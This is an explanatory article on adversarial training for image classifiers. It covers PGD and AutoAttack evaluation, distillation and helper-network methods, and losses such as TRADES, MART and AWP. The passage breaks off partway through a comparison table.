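# Adversarial training with one network, with a robust teacher, and with a helper that learns alongside: why training alone gains less

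## What is adversarial training, and how is its success measured?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. During training, an attack algorithm alters each picture to push the network towards a wrong label, and the network learns from the altered picture with the correct label.

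An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change must stay within a fixed limit, called the *perturbation budget*. In the most common setting, the attacker may move each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. This is called an ℓ∞ bound, after the norm that measures a list of numbers by its largest absolute entry. A person would still recognize a cat in a picture altered this much, so the correct label stays the same.

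In their 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues trace adversarial training to game-theoretic work from 2004 and 2005. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first applied it to neural networks in 2014, by training on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures.

### Why tiny changes add up

A change of 3% per pixel value sounds harmless, and for a random change it is. The trouble comes from the number of pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the point with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input whose weight is positive and raise every input whose weight is negative. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score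 moves by

$$\text{budget} \times \text{average size of a weight} \times \text{number of inputs}.$$

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one input by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003. An attack that changes every input by that amount can lower the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, and starts at 0.5, the correct class has a probability of 62%. The attack lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

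Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the score typically moves by about 0.017, less than a fiftieth of what the attacker achieves. This is why training on noisy pictures is a poor substitute for training on attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tried both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples, while a network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

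Deep networks are not linear, though, so the sum above describes them only partly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly in the region around an input. It found that the adversarial picture was many linear pieces away from the original, and that the attack direction crossed more pieces than random directions tend to. The best direction for the attacker can therefore change along the way, which is a good reason to take several small steps and recompute the direction after each.

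### The objective, and one step of training

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of n pictures it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for the i-th picture, yᵢ for its correct label and δᵢ for the change to the picture. 𝒮 is the set of all changes within the budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss small even after that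 change. Ordinary training is the same outer problem with every δᵢ fixed at zero.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while staying within the budget. One training step in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues goes as follows.

The trainer draws a small batch of pictures and moves each to a random point within the budget. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, in other words whether raising that value would make the answer worse or better. The attack uses only the sign. It moves each value by a fixed step in the harmful direction and then projects the result back into the permitted set:

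$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection Π clips each pixel value to its allowed range. With a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step of size 2 would take it to 109, the projection sets it to 108. A value that began at 3 must stay between 0 and 11, because brightness can't be negative. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and took seven steps of size 2.

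After the attack, the trainer holds the resulting pictures fixed, computes the loss on them with the correct labels, and updates the weights by a small step down the gradient of that loss. For the next batch, PGD computes a new attack against the updated weights. Training uses every picture PGD returns, including those the network still classifies correctly.

The worst-case change depends on the weights, but the update ignores that dependence, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which says that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the loss for the whole problem. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in the experiments.

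To test how close PGD comes to the maximum loss, the same team started it from 100,000 random points around single pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were nearly the same, with none much higher than the rest. From this the team conjectured that a network that withstands PGD withstands any attack based on gradients. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step and needs much less computation. But at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM showed no resistance to PGD, because the one-step attack produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can overfit to them.

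Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training. With seven attack steps per weight update, it needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. According to Bai and colleagues, it usually takes 3 to 30 times as long.

### The data sets and the networks

Most comparisons of training methods use two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred and therefore only 500 training pictures per class instead of 5,000.

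Three networks recur, and their sizes matter a great deal when judging which method is best. MobileNet-V2, designed for phones, has roughly 2.3 million parameters in its ten-class CIFAR form. ResNet-18, a standard network of 18 layers, has about 11.2 million. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design, and about 46.2 million parameters, roughly four times as many as ResNet-18 and twenty times as many as MobileNet-V2. Parameter count is only a rough measure of *capacity*, the complexity of the functions a network can represent.

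### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Two figures describe the result of adversarial training. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. The widened ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Since robust accuracy varies with the attack even for the same network, the figure means little unless the attack is named.

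The ideal measure of success is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testing with an attack gives only an upper bound. A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but a failed one may mean either that the picture is safe or that the attack was too weak. Errors in testing therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

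PGD alone can badly overestimate robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two causes. The first is the fixed step size. The tester has to choose it, the result depends heavily on the choice, and the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so even 1,000 steps may not make PGD a strong test. The second is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes and on 1 minus the probability of the correct class. If a network is extremely confident in the correct class, all of these are close to zero, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

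A network's gradient can vanish without the network being any more robust. For example, multiplying all its output scores by 1,000 wipes out the gradient but leaves every decision unchanged. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with roughly this problem. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but fell to 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

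That broader set is *AutoAttack*, now the standard test. It runs four attacks in turn and counts a picture as lost if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same procedure with a different loss, a ratio of differences between output scores, in which any overall scaling of the scores cancels out, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
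- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all and so still works where gradients have vanished.

None of the four attacks needs tuning for a particular network. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models without random components. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and by more than thirty in 8. A model by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, which fits their conjecture reasonably well for networks trained in their way, but the conjecture fails for defences in general.

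The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for making a WideResNet-34-10 robust on CIFAR-10. One of them, GAIRAT, which gives different training pictures different weights in the loss, ranked first under PGD with twenty steps, at 59.54% accuracy, but last under AutoAttack, at 40.30%. Plain adversarial training, as introduced by Mądry and colleagues, fell only from 55.08% to 51.69%. For this reason, AutoAttack figures deserve more weight than PGD figures wherever both exist.

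AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model whose published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, then to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. The software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy found by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, because a search without gradients shouldn't normally outperform them.

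Small differences in accuracy can be due to chance. With 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, just from which pictures are in the test set. Training the same network again from a different random start adds more variation.

### What the leaderboard adds

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes results comparable by testing models in the same way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and list each model's architecture, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. They exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: networks whose gradients are zero, networks with random components, and networks that run an optimisation for every input. They also mark models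 trained on extra data, which clearly improves both accuracies.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models on the CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget, all published between 2018 and 2024. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49% and their robust accuracy 53.44%. The most robust model, a WideResNet with 94 layers, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the averages over 38 models are much lower, at 66.61% clean and 32.12% robust.

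Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered pictures, a model loses through adversarial training. The leaderboard doesn't show this loss. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, he could find the accuracy of exactly the same architecture after ordinary training, and the robust versions' clean accuracy is on average 7.92 points lower. ResNet-18, for instance, reaches 93.02% after ordinary training. A method that raises robust accuracy by a point may also have lowered clean accuracy, so any comparison should include both figures.

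A model's place on the leaderboard also reflects its size, data and training method together, so readers can't tell which of these accounts for the rank. Isolating the effect of the training method requires experiments in which only the method changes.

### Knowledge distillation

Several methods that compete with the basic recipe add a second network, and most of those build on *knowledge distillation*. In distillation, a large, already trained network, the *teacher*, helps to train a smaller one, which the distillation literature calls the student. Ordinary distillation does not involve attacks. In robust training, the *target network* is the one to be made robust and used, whether or not it has a teacher.

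A classifier's last layer puts out one score per class, z₁ to z_K. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the *temperature*, and ordinary classification uses T = 1. Suppose the teacher's scores for a picture are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At T = 1 the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. At T = 4 they become 52.8%, 32.0% and 15.1%. A higher temperature keeps the classes in the same order and makes the differences among the less likely ones easier to see.

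Such a set of probabilities, one for each class, is called a *soft label*. The usual hard label gives 100% to cat and 0% to every other class. The soft label also shows that the picture looks far more like a dog than a truck, which the original data set doesn't record.

To make the student match the teacher, the trainer needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's:

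$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities agree exactly, and positive otherwise. For example, suppose two students both give cat 60%, but one gives dog 30% and truck 10%, while the other gives dog 10% and truck 30%, the reverse of the teacher's order. The cross-entropy with the hard label is 0.51 for both, since it depends only on the probability of cat. The KL divergence from the teacher at T = 1 is about 0.20 for the first student and 0.33 for the second, so training pushes the second one harder.

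A common training loss combines the two measures:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{T}\,\|\,q^{T})$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the hard label y at temperature 1, and the superscript T marks probabilities at the chosen temperature. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the teacher's term. The factor T² compensates for the KL term's gradients shrinking as the temperature rises. Training changes only the student's weights. Both networks process unaltered pictures, so even a perfect match on the training set does not guarantee how the student will handle attacked pictures.

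## What are the three families, and where do their borders lie?

In the AdaGAT paper, Liu and colleagues sort adversarial training into three families, which they call "progressively advanced". In *single-model training*, one network learns from attacked pictures on its own. In *adversarial distillation*, a smaller target network learns to match the outputs of a large, robust, pre-trained teacher. In *adaptive-helper training*, a small network keeps learning while it assists a larger target. AdaGAT belongs to this family, and its helper, called a *guide*, starts from random weights.

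Liu and colleagues give three reasons for calling distillation limited. Robustness may transfer poorly from a large teacher to a small target, the teacher does not adapt while the target trains, and the method first needs a teacher that is larger and more robust than the target. They say of single-model training only that "its ability to improve robustness is limited", without giving an argument or a citation.

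Earlier work supports the complaint that teachers don't adapt. A robust teacher learns to withstand attacks computed against its own weights, but in distillation the attacks are aimed at the target and change as the target learns. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) found that a teacher's accuracy on these attacks fell during training. *PeerAiD*, by Jung, Jang and colleagues, starts from the same weakness.

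The AdaGAT paper's closest evidence that single-model training gains less is its results table for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and this evidence is weak. The better version of AdaGAT reaches 53.87% under AutoAttack. TRADES, a single-model method whose loss also penalises a network for giving different outputs on the altered and unaltered picture, reaches 53.40%, which is lower by about one standard error. LBGAT, an older guide method, reaches 52.23%, below TRADES. The table includes no distillation methods.

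It also leaves out adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a single-model method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures during training. A table in *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has exactly the same robust accuracies for the six rival methods as AdaGAT's, and adds AWP at 53.90%. One network training alone therefore matches AdaGAT. AdaGAT's tables also omit clean accuracy, on which LBGAT, a guided method, does well. *LAS-AT* reports 88.22% for LBGAT, against 85.72% for TRADES and 85.57% for AWP.

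### Three questions about any method

The division is easier to apply as a set of questions:

1. Does a second network help to train the target?
2. Do the helper's weights change in response to the target?
3. Is the helper larger or smaller than the target?

A method without a helper is single-model training. A frozen helper suggests distillation, and a helper that responds to the target suggests adaptive-helper training. Liu and colleagues also require the helper in the adaptive family to be small, but a larger helper can learn too.

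Papers that use a guide don't require it to be a particular size. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the LBGAT paper, describes its guide as "not necessarily large". In *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a ResNet and a WideResNet swap the roles of guide and target. The guide's size in the AdaGAT paper is unclear, because the description of the experiments names a ResNet-18 but the caption of a table that repeats one of the main CIFAR-10 results names a WideResNet. Whether the helper responds to the target is therefore a better dividing line than size, which is a separate property.

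Cui and colleagues tried both a frozen helper and one that learned alongside the target. In both cases, they trained a WideResNet-34-10 target to give an attacked picture the same scores as the helper gave the unaltered one. The frozen helper was a pair of large networks that had already undergone ordinary training, and the learning helper was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 27.46% with plain adversarial training, 30.20% with the frozen helper and 34.30% with the learning one. Clean accuracy, in the same order, was 60.90%, 67.72% and 66.29%.

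That looks like a gain of four points from letting the helper learn, but the helper also shrank from two large networks to one small one. Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect while developing AdaGAT. They trained a guide alongside the target, once with the target's loss feeding back into the guide and once without. The target was more robust with the feedback, although the guide's clean accuracy was lower. They tested this only with PGD, so the result is only suggestive.

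### One family's target is another's teacher

Distillation papers usually start from a practical need for a small network. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is aimed at phones and other devices with little memory. Its teachers are a WideResNet-34-10 and the wider WideResNet-34-20, and its best-known result is for a ResNet-18 student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also uses ResNet-18 students, with teachers as large as a WideResNet-70-16.

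The guide papers use the WideResNet-34-10 as the target, while Huang and colleagues use it as a finished teacher. Their teacher has a robust accuracy of 51.79% under AutoAttack, only a tenth of a point above the baseline for AdaGAT, plain adversarial training, in that paper's table.

The published accuracies can't be compared directly. Huang and colleagues report 54.23% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained by distillation, slightly more than AdaGAT's 53.87% for a network with four times as many parameters. This doesn't show that distillation is better by a wide margin, because the stronger of Huang and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 teachers has a robust accuracy of 57.71%, whereas AdaGAT's guide learns from unaltered pictures and has no robustness of its own. The distillation result also depends on who runs the experiment. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* reports 52.43% for the same method,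 again with a ResNet-18 target and a WideResNet-34-20 teacher.

Crediting a guide method with the robustness that a WideResNet-34-10 has because of its size would be equally wrong. A fair test would train the same target network on the same images in all three ways and include the teacher's training in the total compute.

### The hard cases

*Self-distillation* has no separate teacher. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), the soft labels come from a running average of the target's own weights:

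$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{target}}$$

If γ were 0.99, each update would move the average 1% of the way towards the target's current weights. The averaged copy fits better under single-model training, because it does no training of its own and everything in it comes from the target's earlier weights. A literal reading of the second question would make it an adaptive helper, since it changes with the target.

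AdaAD, the method of Huang and colleagues, is distillation despite the "adaptive" in its name. What adapts is the attack. Many distillation methods fix a label for each picture and search for the change that moves the target furthest from it. AdaAD lets the teacher answer on the altered picture too, and searches for the change on which the two networks disagree most:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta)\,\|\,T(x+\delta)\big)$$

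S(x+δ) and T(x+δ) are the target's and the teacher's probabilities for the altered picture. The search uses gradients from both networks, but training updates only the target's weights.

Some methods use a frozen helper that is not robust. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the boundary between classes further out than necessary in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Their *helper-based adversarial training* (HAT) counters this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples, with labels from a frozen network that has had only ordinary training. BGAT, the frozen version of Cui and colleagues' method, uses the same kind of helper. Neither method fits AdaGAT's description of distillation, which requires a teacher with superior robustness. BGAT is still distillation in the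 plain sense, since the target network matches a pre-trained network's outputs. HAT is further from distillation because its helper only labels the added examples.

In LAS-AT, the helper is an opponent that chooses the settings of a PGD attack for each picture: a budget between 3 and 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, a step size between 1 and 6, and between 3 and 15 steps. The target trains on the attacked pictures with the data set's ordinary labels. The helper's reward is higher when the attack raises the target's loss and when, after one update, the target does well against a standard attack and on unaltered pictures. As the target grows more robust, the helper moves to larger budgets. Because the helper responds to the target, it belongs in the adaptive family, even though it provides no labels.

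LAS-AT also shows that methods from different families can be combined. Jia and colleagues added their helper to AWP, an improved single-network loss, and raised its robust accuracy from 53.90% to 55.52%. Any ranking of whole families is therefore rather rough.

DYNAT, the 2024 method of Liu, Duan and colleagues, is hard to place in one family. Its guide learns from unaltered pictures while the target trains, and the guide's top class replaces the data set's label. Picking the top class passes no gradient back, so the target's loss can't alter the guide. One could train the guide alone beforehand, save its weights after every update and replay them later with the same result. DYNAT's guide therefore trains at the same time as the target but doesn't respond to it, although AdaGAT's introduction counts the method as adaptive. The 2024 paper describes DYNAT as a mix of adversarial distillation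 and adversarial training.

In the last two cases, the teacher also learns. PeerAiD trains a second network, the peer, alongside the target, using attacks aimed at the target. Jung and colleagues call this distillation, and their targets are small, but it is adaptive-helper training because the peer's training data depends on the target at every step.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that works in rounds. First, a large robust teacher trains a compact target, using AdaAD's loss in the main version. The target's weights are then frozen while the teacher learns from its predictions. Finally, the refined teacher is frozen again and continues to train the same target. The two never learn at the same time, and the first round alone would be ordinary distillation. But the teacher's later weights depend on this particular target, so the whole procedure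 is adaptive.

| Method | Does the helper respond to the target? | Helper's size | Closest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | It is an average of the target | Same | Single-model |
| AdaAD | No | Larger | Distillation |
| BGAT | No | Larger | Distillation, without a robust teacher |
| HAT | No | Not essential | Distillation, loosely |
| DYNAT | No, it learns independently | Either | Between distillation and adaptive |
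| LBGAT, AdaGAT | Yes | Usually smaller | Adaptive |
| LAS-AT | Yes | Similar or smaller | Adaptive |
| PeerAiD | Yes | Can be equal | Adaptive |
| CARD | Yes, between rounds | Larger | Adaptive |

### What "limited" could mean

The claim that single-model training is limited could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim could be about networks of a fixed size, meaning that a given small network becomes less robust when trained alone than with a helper. This is usually what distillation researchers mean. Huang and colleagues write that adversarial training has limited performance on compressed networks, and Li and colleagues say much the same of compact ones. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), an early paper on the method, reports that its target networks were more robust than similar networks after adversarial training alone. The claim can be tested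 by training the same target network both ways. Even if it holds, it matters little to someone who can use a larger network.

The limit could instead lie in the data. Perhaps 50,000 pictures are too few for a network training alone, whatever its size, to learn to handle attacked pictures it hasn't seen. One can test this by enlarging the network with the data held fixed, and then adding data. A teacher trained on extra pictures can distort the comparison, because its soft labels pass on to the target some of what the teacher learned from data the single model never had.

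The strongest version of the claim that training alone gains less is that single-model training is limited in principle, so no amount of size, data or compute would let it match training with a helper. Distillation is a poor argument for this, because the first teacher in any chain of robust teachers must have become robust without a robust teacher, often by single-model training. This objection doesn't apply to guides, which have no robustness to pass on, but a guide method would still have to beat the best single networks of any size to support the claim.

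Liu and colleagues don't say which of these they mean. Their CIFAR-10 experiments don't vary the target's design or the training images, so they can't show whether a larger network or more data would remove the limit.

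## How much can a better loss get out of one network?

Someone who trains without a helper can still change the loss while keeping the same network and training pictures. The best-known alternatives to plain adversarial training, published between 2019 and 2021, aim to raise robust accuracy without losing much clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy.

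### The conflict between clean and robust accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple task on which no classifier can have both. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

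The strong feature x₁ matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who is allowed to change each feature by 0.06 can move that mean to 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. This attack doesn't flip the strong feature, because 0.06 is too small a change to turn +1 into −1.

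Using both kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. In 100 typical inputs, the strong feature is misleading in five. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four of those five right, which means siding with the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attacker creates exactly this contradiction in the other 95 inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19. In general, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

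$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

When p is 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data wouldn't change this, because the limit comes from the task itself.

The proof depends on three premises: the strong feature is sometimes wrong, the weak features are so noisy that the two classes overlap, and the budget is at least 2η, enough to reverse the lean of every weak feature. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues objected that real image classes don't overlap like this. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, about seven times the budget of 0.031, which is measured in the same norm.

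If classes are at least twice the budget apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each picture to the class with the nearest possible member. With a gap of 0.212, an attacked picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. But building this classifier requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, and Yang and colleagues could only measure the pictures in the data set.

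A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In each task, one fragile feature always reveals the label, so a simple algorithm can learn to classify unaltered inputs perfectly. Yet any learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family, hardly better than guessing between two classes.

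Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is the obstacle on CIFAR-10 too. After plain adversarial training, their network correctly classified 99.8% of the unaltered training pictures and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test pictures, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. So a network can be accurate on both unaltered and attacked versions of pictures it has seen, and the conflict between the two goals appears on new pictures. The separation of the classes is a good argument that the conflict is avoidable on this data set, but someone with 50,000 training pictures still faces it in practice.

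### TRADES: a separate term for robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors a network makes under attack into two kinds:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of pictures the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. Zhang and colleagues measured a natural error of 12.7% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and, using twenty steps of PGD, a boundary error of 40.3%, for a total of 53.0%.

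TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has one term for each kind of error:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f(x) stands for the network's output probabilities. The cross-entropy term uses the unaltered picture and rewards the correct answer. The KL term penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered pictures, which pushes the decision boundary away from the picture. This term doesn't use the correct label, so the attack inside it looks for the change that moves the network's output furthest, whether or not the original answer was right. Because the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered picture, the attack first adds a little random noise to get a nonzero gradient to follow.

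Plain adversarial training has only one term, the cross-entropy on the attacked picture, so the trainer can't adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness. In TRADES, the trainer can adjust it with the weight β. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a line cut into stripes as wide as the budget, with alternating labels. As β approaches zero, training favours a classifier that follows every stripe, which makes no mistakes on unaltered points but lets an attacker move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A very large β favours a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, which no attack can change but which is wrong half the time.

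On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues measured the following:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. As β increases, the network therefore loses steadily more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains.

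Other changes to training can improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, to TRADES with a weight of 6. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The benefit depends on the loss, because dropout did not make plain adversarial training more robust.

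### MART and AWP

The KL term in TRADES asks for consistent answers, even when the network is consistently wrong. MART, introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, treats pictures differently according to whether the network gets them right before any attack. In the notation used above, with x′ for the attacked picture, its loss is

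$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1 - f_y(x)\big)$$

where f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the unaltered picture. If that probability is 90%, the KL term counts with a factor of 0.1. If it is 20%, the factor is 0.8, so a picture that the network gets badly wrong counts eight times as much.

The first term also differs from TRADES. It uses the attacked picture, and it adds a penalty for the most probable wrong class to the usual cross-entropy:

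$$\mathrm{BCE} = -\log f_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')\Big)$$

Suppose the network assigns the correct class a probability of 50% under attack. If a single wrong class has 40%, the extra penalty is 0.51. If nine wrong classes share the remaining 50% equally, the penalty is only 0.06. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69 in both cases, although the network is much closer to a wrong prediction in the first.

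AWP leaves the formula for the loss alone and changes the weights at which training computes it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey, accordingly list it among the weight strategies. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, noticed that a network's robustness carries over better from training to test pictures when small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. They therefore train against a worst-case change to the weights as well as to the pictures:

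$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here w stands for the network's weights, v for the change to them, and ρ for the loss on attacked pictures. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments γ is 0.005, so the change to each layer can be at most half a percent of the size of that layer's weights.

A training step begins with an ordinary PGD attack on a batch of pictures. The trainer then moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch and computes the usual training gradient at these worse weights. The trainer then restores the original weights and applies the gradient to them. This adds about 8% to the training time. Random changes to the weights work much less well. They had to be over a hundred times larger before they had much effect on the loss, and by then they made the network hard to train.

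AWP raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 variant from 52.79% to 55.39% under a 20-step PGD attack. It works with any loss, so Wu and colleagues could also combine it with TRADES and MART.

### The losses compared on one network

In the DYNAT paper, Liu and colleagues compare the single-model methods on a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues tested the same methods on the same architecture. All robust accuracies in the table were measured with AutoAttack.

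| Method | Clean, DYNAT paper | Robust, DYNAT paper | Clean, AWP paper | Robust, AWP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.17% | 51.69% | 86.07% | 52.60% |
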